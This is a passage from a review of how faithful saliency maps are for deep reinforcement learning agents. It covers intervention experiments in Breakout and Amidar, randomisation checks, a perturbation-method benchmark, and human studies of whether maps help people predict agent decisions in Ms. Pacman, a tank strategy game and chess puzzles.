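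The next step is to test the claim by changing the game's internal state. Most saliency maps are made by changing only the pixels. Blurring the ball in Breakout, for example, produces a frame that never appears in the real game, and the ball's position in the game stays the same. If a researcher instead changes the ball's position in the game's internal state, the game draws a normal frame with the ball somewhere else.

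An edit to the game can also change too much. Moving Ms. Pacman across the maze to test her response to one ghost also changes her distance from the others. Atrey, Clary and Jensen call this a "fat-hand" intervention. They wanted edits that change the game but preserve the concept being tested, such as sliding the whole wall of bricks sideways in Breakout, which moves the tunnel but leaves it intact.

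### Three case studies

They ran their tests in Toybox, a set of Atari games in which researchers can move any object. They trained actor-critic (A2C) agents on Breakout and Amidar, and made gradient, blur and object saliency maps of the same edited scenes. They measured an object's saliency as the map's average brightness in a box around it.

If a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels through the bricks, a tunnel should stay about equally bright on the saliency map wherever it is. Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested this by sliding the bricks sideways. The tunnel became brighter when it moved right and dimmer when it moved left. This might have been because the paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original saliency pattern still did not carry over to the new layout. It also did not carry over when they mirrored the bricks alone, or the bricks,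 ball and paddle together. They conclude that the brightness depended strongly on location, and that a tunnel appearing just before a region lights up doesn't mean the tunnel caused it to light up.

**The score in Amidar.** In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. To test the hypothesis that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a familiar game, Atrey, Clary and Jensen altered the displayed score in four ways and followed 50 games with each alteration for 1,000 steps.

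The agent played worse in every condition, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency over time.

| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | none given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
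| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The paper's text describes the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but its table shows that three of the four are significant and only the one for the fixed score is not. This error matters little because almost any correlation is significant with 1,000 time steps, and the p-values are too small anyway, since successive steps are not independent.

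Atrey, Clary and Jensen correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps went with very different play. But the map correctly marked the score as important, because tampering with the score harmed the agent. There is also no reason to expect the score's brightness to fall when the number is false. A driver with a broken speedometer relies on it just as much as before, and drives worse as a result. The brightness could not show how the agent used the score, or how badly it would play with a wrong one.

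**Distance to enemies.** Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the Amidar maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested this by recording the distance and object saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames. Only one enemy clearly fitted the pattern, with a correlation of −0.275 (closer meant brighter). Another had a correlation of 0.119, in the wrong direction. The paper lists −0.298 for a third, but its p-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of about −0.03, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039.

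The evidence from the blur maps is less one-sided than the paper suggests. In the recorded frames, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. Moving the enemies removed this relationship for four of them and left a weak one (−0.126) for the first. But some of these experiments were small. The figures for the second enemy imply only about 115 observations, which would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about six times in ten. A straight-line analysis could also miss the effect of distance if the agent ignores enemies until they are a few steps away. There is good evidence that distance was not a major influence on these maps, but weaker evidence that it had no influence.

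### Whether the agent should have treated the moved tunnel the same way

The Breakout test assumes that an agent that has learned about tunnels will respond to all of them alike, but nothing in the network guarantees this. Its convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, so they can detect a gap on the left or the right. But the later layers have separate weights for each position, so training can link a gap on the left to an action without linking a gap on the right to any. The filters aren't symmetrical either, so a mirrored scene is new to the network.

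The agent may never have needed to generalise during training. Zahavy and colleagues' Breakout agent dug its tunnel on the left, and the critic's map in Greydanus and colleagues' example highlighted the far left. An agent that always digs in the same place sees few tunnels elsewhere. It could learn a rule such as "when these bricks are gone, keep the ball over here", which works in normal play. In the cases of the ignored pellet and the useless shooting position, Annasamy and Sycara's agents behaved much as if they had learned such rules.

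If the Breakout agent had such a rule, the change in its saliency map when the tunnel moved would be accurate. The mistake would be the viewer's use of the word "tunnel" to interpret the map. To find out whether the agent has such a rule, a researcher would have to record both what the agent does after the tunnel moves and what the map shows.

| After the tunnel moves | Agent still sends the ball there | Agent no longer does |
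|---|---|---|
| Tunnel stays bright | The agent probably has a general rule, and the map fits it | The network responds to the tunnel but does not aim at it |
| Tunnel goes dim | The map misses something the agent uses | The rule is tied to a location, and the map fits it |

Atrey, Clary and Jensen measured the saliency in this experiment but not where the agent sent the ball, so their result could belong in either cell of the bottom row, one for an unfaithful map and the other for a faithful one. They nearly make this point when they say that an agent's concepts may differ a lot from those a person uses to describe the game.

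Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence against what people infer from saliency maps than against the maps themselves. But someone trying to understand an agent can still be misled. Anyone who knows Breakout will see a bright gap in the wall as a tunnel, and the map doesn't show that the agent's rule covers only a few columns of bricks. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* concludes that saliency maps are useful as a source of hypotheses but do not explain behaviour without other evidence.

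### Scrambling the network

The randomisation check tests whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned, and it doesn't require interpreting the game. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it for image classifiers. Researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it learned, and then compute the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on the learning.

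A good saliency map should change when the network's weights are scrambled. For example, if a network with two inputs has the output $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, its gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$. With weights of 5 and 0.1, the first input is bright on the map and the second is nearly black. If scrambling changes the weights to 0.3 and 4, the bright spot moves to the second input.

In the usual version, researchers scramble the output layer first, then the layer before it as well, and so on back to the pixels. After each step they make a new map and measure its similarity to the original. A method that fails might be detecting edges, which are in the same places whatever the network has learned. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights. Rosynski and colleagues got their best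 pictures of Atari agents with this method.

A method can easily pass the check without producing faithful maps. For example, a program that turned a faithful map upside down would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. Failing is also less decisive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed its tests, which used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. A fair conclusion is that a method that fails on a given agent needs other support before anyone relies on its maps of that agent.

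Huber, Weitz and colleagues ran this check over 1,000 steps of Pacman and found that their argmax relevance maps are not specific to one action. If the maps for two actions look nearly alike, even a skilled viewer can't use them to work out which action the agent will take. The maps depended on the learned weights, but too little on those of the fully connected layers. The researchers add that methods that do distinguish between outputs tend to have other faults, such as noisy maps.

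### A benchmark of perturbation maps

Huber, Limmer and André describe their study as the first computational comparison of how faithful different saliency maps are for deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained a DQN agent on each of four games (Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders) and compared five methods that alter the frame and observe the output. SARFA and the blur map by Greydanus and colleagues were made for agents, while the other three methods came from image classification. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a plain square over the frame, RISE covers random parts of it many times, and LIME divides it into irregular patches and fits a simple model to the effect of removing them.

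To compare the methods fairly, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings for LIME, RISE and the other methods. They chose settings that scored well on their fidelity test and took at most three seconds per map. Researchers usually adjust such settings until the maps look reasonable, which favours plausible maps over faithful ones.

Most of the methods passed the randomisation check. The main exception was the blur map, which changed little when the researchers scrambled the output layer. To find out whether the blur or the formula was at fault, they changed one at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action largely fixed the problem. The formula was therefore at fault, as Puri and colleagues had argued from examples. LIME did poorly on one of the three similarity measures, but this is probably harmless, because its patches have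 the same hard edges however the network is scrambled.

The fidelity test inserts pixels into a frame that starts as entirely black or entirely random noise. It restores 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with the brightest on the saliency map. If those pixels matter most, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. The score is the area under the recovery curve. Huber, Limmer and André measured the Q-value and the advantage of the chosen action separately. They used 1,000 states per game and included random maps for comparison.

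The table shows the results for the advantage, which bears more directly on why the agent chose one action over another. Higher values are better.

| Game | SARFA, black | Blur, black | Random map, black | SARFA, noise | Blur, noise | Random map, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.03 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −1.52 | −0.76 |
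| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

When the test starts from black, SARFA is far better than a random map in every game, and the blur map is only slightly better. SARFA's average falls below the random map's in all four games when the test starts from noise. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the scores vary so much between states that this difference means little, but in Pac-Man and Frostbite it is too large to be explained by chance.

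The reason is that these SARFA maps were made by blacking out parts of the frame. When Huber, Limmer and André blurred those parts instead, SARFA's score in the noise test rose from −0.74 to 1.12 in Pac-Man and from 0.20 to 0.73 in Frostbite, but its scores in the black test dropped to about the level of a random map. Occlusion Sensitivity's scores changed in the same way when they switched its squares from black to grey.

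This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know "what the agent was looking at". How much a pixel matters to the network depends on what replaces it, and a viewer who sees only the finished heatmap doesn't know what the replacement was. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so blacking out an object roughly removes it. The black test is therefore the more natural one for questions such as "would the agent have turned left without the ghost?", and SARFA is the best of these methods for answering them.

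No method was best in every test. For the Q-value in Frostbite, Occlusion Sensitivity did best when starting from a black image, scoring 5.65 against 1.53 for SARFA and 0.51 for a random map. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best on most measures.

The benchmark also has weaknesses. A black screen with a few restored pixels looks nothing like a frame of the game, and some of the agents gave it strongly negative values. The researchers used only one agent per game, and they tuned the methods on the same kind of test they later used to compare them. These problems are unlikely to explain the big gaps between SARFA and the blur map in the black test, but they might explain small differences in the rankings.

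### Newer tests

Beylier and colleagues found that the method also affects how much saliency falls on objects. In their custom Pong game, gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put most of it on the paddles, balls and scores. A map concentrated on objects is easier to read, but it doesn't necessarily show more accurately what drives the agent.

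They also doubled the size of the ball and made saliency maps before training began. The larger ball had a much bigger share of the saliency, even though the network had learned nothing, so some of a large object's brightness comes from its size. Comparing the same scene before and after training, as Beylier and colleagues do, removes much of this effect, but someone who has only a single map of a trained agent can't make that comparison.

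Maier and colleagues have begun to supply the missing ground truth. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow, and checked that it reproduces the original emulator's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. Because every step of the program is known, a saliency map of it can be checked for correctness. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, but an ordinary gradient map of this connection was zero everywhere, wrongly suggesting that the joystick has no effect. The gradient was zero because the cannon's position is a whole number, which a tiny change in the input doesn't alter. After Maier and colleagues smoothed that step, all of the saliency for "right" fell on the cannon. They have not yet compared saliency methods this way or put a trained agent inside the system, so the demonstration shows only that a gradient map can be blank where a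 strong influence exists.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) also relies on direct intervention. It presents a benchmark for explanations of agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model reads a written explanation and predicts what the agent will do in a new state. The paper assumes that editing the state and rerunning the agent is faithful by construction, and that scores for individual features are useful but possibly noisy. This is an assumption rather than a finding, but it follows the same reasoning as Atrey, Clary and Jensen's experiments.

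Researchers have also tested heatmaps of vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies learn largely from demonstrations, so they are only loosely related to the Atari agents. For a robot closing a jar, *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that attention maps spread widely over irrelevant background, while maps made by intervening on the input highlighted the gripper and the jar lid. This is evidence that a region can receive attention without affecting the movement much.

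*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) goes further by running the whole task again after each change. It removes the parts of the input that a method ranks highest, restarts the robot from the same position and records whether it still succeeds. Rankings based on complete runs identified the critical information better than rankings based on how much the next movement changed. But whichever method was used, the robot rarely succeeded with only the top-ranked parts, so even the better rankings left out much of what it needed. Nearly all saliency maps of Atari agents measure the immediate change in output, so they could miss an object that hardly alters the next move but still determines how the game ends.

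## Experiments in which people predict single decisions

If a saliency map explains a decision, people who see it should predict the agent better than people who don't. Two experiments have tested this with reinforcement learning agents, one on Ms. Pacman and one on a small strategy game, and neither found an overall improvement. A third experiment instead measured how well chess players solved puzzles when given saliency maps of a chess engine's moves, and it reported a large improvement with one kind of map. The experiments also differ in when people saw the maps and what the comparison group saw.

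### Maps in place of screenshots

Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on 40 people at the University of Pittsburgh. These maps shade each object according to the effect of hiding it from the agent. The agent was a variant of DQN that played Ms. Pacman. It received the pixels and extra input layers marking where each kind of object was. Participants watched clips on a projector in groups and wrote their answers on paper.

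In the matching task, participants watched a five-second clip twice and then saw three object maps, one each from before, during and after the agent's crucial move. They had to say whether the maps came from that clip, as they did in half of the 20 trials. In the other half, the maps came from a clip in which Ms. Pacman was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants couldn't answer from her position alone.

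Participants averaged 61.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The standard deviation was 14 points and the 95% interval runs from about 56.5% to 65.5%, so participants clearly did better than chance. But their ability was modest, since someone who recognised about one clip in five and guessed the rest would score roughly the same. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten, so people may still have been learning to read the maps when the task ended.

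Iyer and colleagues also ranked the clips by how many participants answered "match". A matching clip outranked a non-matching one 81% of the time. This figure is more impressive, but it measures the combined answers of 40 people rather than one viewer's ability.

For the prediction task, participants watched new clips that stopped just before Ms. Pacman had to choose a direction. Twenty of them then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other 20 saw object maps of the same frames. In ten trials, they predicted her next move and circled the objects they thought had influenced it. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%. If the reported spreads of 12.8 and 10.4 points are standard deviations, a 95% interval for the difference is

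$$1.5 \pm 2.02\sqrt{\frac{12.8^2}{20} + \frac{10.4^2}{20}} \approx 1.5 \pm 7.5,$$

or about −6 to +9 points. An experiment of this size could reliably detect only a difference of ten points or more. Iyer and colleagues conclude that maps and screenshots were "equally helpful", which is stronger than the data allow.

The comparison also doesn't show what a map adds to a screenshot, because the map group saw maps instead of screenshots. An object map leaves out the walls and turns ghosts, dots and cherries into shaded patches. Any benefit from the shading had to outweigh this loss of detail before the map group could do better. People normally see a map beside the game or laid over it, but no group in the experiment saw it that way. Both groups had also just watched the clip, which may have given them most of the information they used to make their predictions.

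Even the level of accuracy is hard to judge, because Iyer and colleagues don't report the chance level across the ten trials. Walls blocked some directions, so a random guess would be right half the time at some junctions and a third of the time at others.

The last map could also contain traces of the answer, because it showed the decision point and was computed using the Q-value of the action the agent chose there. The leak is probably small, since Q-values mostly reflect how good the whole situation is. But anyone who benefited from it would have read the answer from the map instead of working it out from the agent's reasons.

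### The cherry trial

The averages don't show the large differences between trials. A test of whether the effect of the maps varied from trial to trial gave p = 0.005. The screenshot group did better in one trial (p = 0.027) and the map group in two (p = 0.007 and p = 0.025). None of these three results would be significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons, which requires p below 0.005, so the evidence that the effect varied is stronger than the evidence of an effect in any particular trial.

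One of the trials that favoured the maps shows how a saliency map might correct a human assumption. Ms. Pacman was moving down and could either turn left towards a cherry or continue towards some dots. She continued down. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted that she would turn left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60% predicted that she would keep going down, and they circled the dark patches below her.

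People who know the game see a cherry as a prize, but this agent evidently preferred the dots. The map group may have avoided the mistake because the shading drew their attention to the dots, or because they no longer recognised the cherry and so were less tempted by it. Testing a map laid over the screenshot would help separate these explanations, since the cherry would stay recognisable. Even in this favourable case, 40% of the map group failed to predict the move.

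Iyer and colleagues suggest testing maps in situations where people can't readily predict the agent's decision from the screen. This is sensible, but researchers would have to identify those situations before looking at the results. Iyer and colleagues also suspect that a longer tutorial would have improved the scores, which is consistent with participants' improvement during the matching task.

### A strategy game with four choices

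Anderson and colleagues' experiment with 124 non-experts avoided the substitution problem because everyone could see the game. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, gives more detail about how participants reached their answers. The participants were mostly engineering and science students at Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, but 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

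The researchers built the game to keep the number of choices small. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at every step it has to attack something in one of them. It gains points by damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. When it destroys its target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

The agent estimated six kinds of future reward separately and added them to get the total Q-value for an action. *Reward bars* showed the six estimates for each action as a bar chart. A viewer could see, for instance, that the agent expected a large gain from destroying an enemy fort and a small loss from damaging a friendly one.

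The program made the saliency maps by changing one property of one object at a time and measuring how the agent's estimate changed. It removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a large fort small, turned a city into a fort, or altered an object's health by 30%. Each kind of change had its own heatmap. In the tutorial, the researchers described the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

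This agent was far simpler than an Atari agent. Its networks had a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, and their input consisted of seven small images that separated attributes such as health, size, and friend or enemy. Viewers of the saliency maps therefore didn't have to guess whether a bright fort mattered to the agent because of its size or its health. Most Atari maps don't separate attributes this way, so the experiment tested saliency maps under relatively good conditions.

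A control group saw no explanations, a second group saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. Everyone saw the same 14 decisions in a session of about two hours. At each decision, participants looked at the game, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's move and, except in the control group, the explanation for it. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each of the others.

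### What people wrote about the agent

After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers scored each description against four basic ideas, worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies instead of friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer insights and deducted some for misconceptions.

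| Comparison of description scores | People on each side | p-value | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against none | 30 and 31 | 0.005 | 0.74 |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 62 and 62 | 0.0123 | 0.46 |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | 61 and 63 | 0.0858 | 0.31 |

The last column follows from the reported test statistics. The group with both explanations beat the control group by about 23 points, but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement.

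Saliency maps seemed to help, but the evidence is not firm. The 95% interval for their effect runs from about −0.04 to 0.67 standard deviations, which includes both no benefit and a substantial one. The experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least half a standard deviation.

The comparison of everyone who saw maps with everyone who didn't also combines two different displays. The group with only maps saw one row of five maps, for the action the agent chose. The group with both maps and reward bars could open a row of five maps for each of the 24 bars, up to 120 maps in total. If the second group learned more, the extra maps and the bars could each have contributed.

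The saliency maps may have been at a small disadvantage by chance. In the group with maps alone, 68% were experienced strategy players, compared with 84% of the control group. Experienced players in these two groups tended to write better descriptions, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.44. The researchers considered experienced players evenly spread across the groups and did not adjust for experience.

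The scoring favoured the reward bars over the saliency maps. Participants earned 25 points for recognising that the agent maximises its score, and the bars displayed that score. Of the 46 participants who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars. The bars also revealed that the agent avoided damaging its allies more than it should have, a flaw it had learned from random moves during training. Eight participants noticed this flaw, all of whom had seen the bars.

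Fifteen participants noticed that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants had seen maps, so a split at least this favourable to the maps would happen by chance about one time in seven. A map could plausibly reveal such a change by showing the agent's own health becoming important, but these numbers are weak evidence that it did.

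### What people predicted

Anderson and colleagues found no significant overall difference in prediction accuracy between the four groups, and nobody seemed to get better at predicting as the session went on. The results varied far more between decisions than between explanations.

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the control group predicted correctly |
| 4, 7, 10 and 12 | No group did better than the 25% expected from guessing |
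| 6, 9 and 11 | The control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst |

At decision 5, the map had only one enemy, and nearly everyone expected the agent to attack it. Such a decision can't show whether an explanation helps, because people's predictions have almost no room to improve. Few decisions remain on which a moderate benefit could appear.

The low scores are more informative. Participants guessing at random should be right about a quarter of the time, so scores below that level suggest that they shared a wrong idea about the agent. At decision 4, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city. Most participants expected the agent to attack the tank, either to protect the city or because the tank was weak, but it attacked something else. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there were no other enemies, and none of its six kinds of reward was for destroying a tank.

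Only 19 people predicted this move, and 13 of them had seen reward bars. A participant with bars explained that destroying an enemy base brings more points than destroying a tank. One with saliency maps reasoned as a human commander might, writing that "before attacking you need to save your territory first". A saliency map can show that the agent ignores the tank only by leaving it dark, and viewers may easily overlook a dark object. The bars didn't always help. At decision 10, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who saw only the bars predicted wrongly.

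Participants saw each map only after predicting the decision it explained, so these predictions do not test whether a map makes its own decision clear. At decision 8, for example, they could use only the maps from decisions 1 to 7 and from three practice rounds. To benefit, they had to remember those maps, work out a general rule and apply it to a new situation. Anderson and colleagues chose this design to find out whether people can combine explanations of single decisions into an understanding of the whole policy. Their result is evidence that people don't easily do this with a few local explanations, but it provides little evidence about whether a viewer understands a decision better with its map on the screen.

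Showing the map first has its own drawback, as in the Ms. Pacman experiment. Gyevnar and Towers suggest variations on the task, such as predicting the agent's next several actions or the action it ranks worst. Asking for the worst action would be useful when people see a map of the chosen action, since that map would be less likely to reveal the answer.

### Too many maps and too little use of them

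The group that saw both explanations wrote the best descriptions but sometimes made the worst predictions. The researchers attribute this to overload. At decision 6, a participant in the control group correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who saw both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the friend-or-enemy map and a preference for healthier enemies, and picked the wrong quadrant.

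The timing supports this account. At every decision, showing both explanations together added more time, relative to the control group, than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who saw reward bars reported more mental effort than those who saw maps alone (p = 0.007), so the saliency maps were the less demanding explanation, at least when there were only five of them.

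The journal version also analyses the reasons participants gave for their predictions. The table shows how often the average participant used each kind of reason over the 14 decisions.

| Group | Current state of the game | Agent's earlier moves | Earlier explanations | Guess at the coming explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 11.6 | 1.7 | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 11.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
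| Reward bars | 9.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Both | 10.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

People with saliency maps reasoned almost like people with no explanation. They looked at the objects on the screen and rarely mentioned the maps. People with reward bars more often imagined what the next bars would look like and used them to predict the agent's move. In the group with both explanations, 91% of the explanations people imagined involved only the bars.

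This suggests that people may hardly have used the maps, which would explain why the maps made no visible difference to prediction. It is hard to be sure, because someone who writes that the target is "a small enemy fort" with low health may have learned from the maps that size and health matter, but the researchers would have counted this as a reason based on the current game. They acknowledge the problem and suggest asking participants to point out the information they used.

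### Giving credit for near misses

A prediction test that counts only exact answers discards information. If the agent sees two attacks as almost equally good, a person who picks the second understands it better than a person who picks the worst. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, therefore rescored the tank predictions with partial credit. Their main measure is the loss in value,

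$$LV = V(\hat a) - V(a_i),$$

where $V(\hat a)$ is the agent's estimate for the action it chose and $V(a_i)$ is its estimate for the action that participant $i$ predicted. At the first decision, the agent's four Q-values were 31, −28, −284 and −313. Someone who predicted the second-best action lost 59 points, while someone who predicted the worst lost 344. A second measure, the loss in rank, counts only how many places down the agent's list the prediction was.

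The groups still did not differ significantly, by value (p = 0.87) or by rank (p = 0.59). Koujalgi and colleagues also treated each group's predictions as votes and compared the resulting order with the agent's. The control group and the saliency group each came first or tied for first in 8 of the 14 decisions, the group with reward bars in 7 and the group with both in 10. Harsh scoring is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the original analysis found no significant difference. But with about 30 people per group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only a difference of around 0.7 standard deviations or more, so both analyses could have missed a small benefit.

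Their new experiment shows how much the results depend on which decisions people are asked to predict. It used charts of the agent's scores, not saliency maps, in a larger variant of noughts and crosses. Of 86 participants, 10 predicted the first move correctly, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. No explanation could have shown much benefit on the fourth move, where the agent took the winning square. When predictions could earn partial credit, the only significant difference (p = 0.042) was that people with one particular pair of charts did worse on the first move.

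### Chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues report the most favourable results for saliency maps, from their test of SARFA with 40 chess players. The players were rated between 1600 and 2000, the level of experienced club players. They had to find the correct move in 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
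|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur-style score (Greydanus and colleagues) | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object score (Iyer and colleagues) | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

In chess, all three methods removed one piece at a time, so only their scoring formulas differed. Players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles with SARFA than with no map. Puri and colleagues report neither a significance test nor the number of answers in each condition. If the 600 answers were evenly divided and independent, a 95% interval would run from about 5 to 26 points. But answers from the same player or to the same puzzle are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

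The paper's text describes the object maps as "marginally better" than no map, but in its table they are far worse in both accuracy and time. The headline claim that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts time by 31% over existing methods doesn't match the table either. SARFA ranks above no map in both the text and the table, but the exact numbers may not be reliable.

A larger problem is that a player can use a good map to solve a puzzle without knowing anything about how the agent works. Each puzzle has a correct move, and the maps highlight pieces that mattered for the move that the chess engine Stockfish chose. If Stockfish chose the correct move, a good map shows the player which pieces are involved in the solution. The player can then concentrate on those pieces, calculate the variations and check the solution, and would get just as much help if a strong player had marked the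 same pieces.

Puri and colleagues had the material for such a comparison, because three experts rated above 2200 had marked the important pieces in 100 other puzzles. The researchers used these marks to score the maps automatically. Showing the experts' marks to one group of players would have revealed how much of the improvement came from having any good hint. To test whether players understood the engine, the researchers could have asked them to predict Stockfish's move after a highlighted pawn was removed, or in positions where Stockfish makes mistakes.

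Stockfish 10 is also not a deep reinforcement learning agent. It searches possible continuations and evaluates positions with a heuristic formula. The researchers also made maps for LeelaZero, which is a deep reinforcement learning agent, but did not test those maps with players.

The poor results with the other maps may be more relevant to explanation. Players who saw the blur-style maps answered slightly faster but less accurately than players with no map. Puri and colleagues say these maps confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. But such a map can accurately show what changes the engine's evaluation, like the white queen in the earlier example. If the numbers are right, highlighting changed players' answers even when it didn't help them answer the question.

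### The same test with an image classifier

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran a similar prediction test on an image classifier. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar images and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw relevance propagation maps of those 12 images. As in the tank experiment, nobody saw a map of the case they had to predict.

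Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% without (p = 0.045). That difference of 5.6 points is less than one extra photograph out of 14, and its 95% interval runs from barely above zero to about 11 points. The network labeled 10 of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, sometimes wrongly, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, better than participants did on average with or without maps.

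The maps had a much larger effect on which features people believed the network used. Features that a map could highlight, such as legs, ears or outlines, made up 83.9% of the features mentioned by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those mentioned by people who didn't. Evidently, people who noticed a feature still didn't know what the network would do when that feature was partly hidden or seen from another angle. Alqaraawi and colleagues also point out that a map can't highlight general properties such as contrast or lighting, and may draw people's attention away from them.

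People were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted its output correctly for 79.4% of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those in which it detected an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. When the network missed an animal, the saliency map usually highlighted very little, so viewers had little to learn from. An agent's map has the same weakness when the important fact is that the agent failed to respond to something, such as the enemy tank.

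This experiment had some advantages over the tank experiment. The researchers chose examples that resembled each test image, and they avoided images that pilot participants had found almost impossible or very easy. Classifiers are also easier to explain than agents. The small benefit is therefore a plausible estimate of the effect size to look for with agents, but it is not evidence that such an effect exists.

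Iyer and colleagues' experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a benefit of 5.6 points. It would have needed nearly 70 people per group, instead of 20, to have the usual 80% chance. Its null result is therefore compatible with the classifier result.

### Later studies of agents

Newer prediction experiments with agents mostly test other kinds of explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, first without written explanations and then with them. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), 81 participants predicted an agent's choices in a grid world, and one comparison group saw a heatmap. The heatmap looked like a saliency map, but it showed how valuable the agent considered each position rather than which parts of its input affected a decision.

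Research on saliency maps for agents has continued, but with easier tests. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) introduced a new method and showed people maps from three games, including Enduro and Seaquest. Participants were asked, yes or no, whether a map's explanation matched their understanding and seemed reasonable. A map that confirms a mistaken belief would do well on this test. In the cherry trial, most people in the screenshot group would probably have found a bright cherry more reasonable than the dark dots that matched the agent's actual move. Towers and colleagues tested SARFA maps of Ms. Pacman with questions that had right answers, but they asked about the agent's goal, not its next action.

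None of these experiments asked people what change to the scene would have changed the agent's decision. The cherry trial would have suited this question. After learning that Ms. Pacman went down, one group could see the game with a map laid over it and another could see the game alone. Both groups would then say what she would have done if the dots below her had been missing, and the researchers could check their answers by removing the dots and running the agent again. Because everyone would already know the original move, the map could not help simply by revealing it.

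## Experiments in which people judge whole agents and their goals

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent usually cares less about its next move than about whether it plays well for sound reasons, whether it is better than another agent, and which reward it pursues. In three experiments, researchers asked such questions of people who had seen saliency maps of Atari agents. The maps seemed to help when they exposed a flaw that the researchers had planted. They made no significant difference to people's judgements of three Pacman agents, and people who used them to identify an agent's goal did no better than guessing.

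### Exposing a planted flaw

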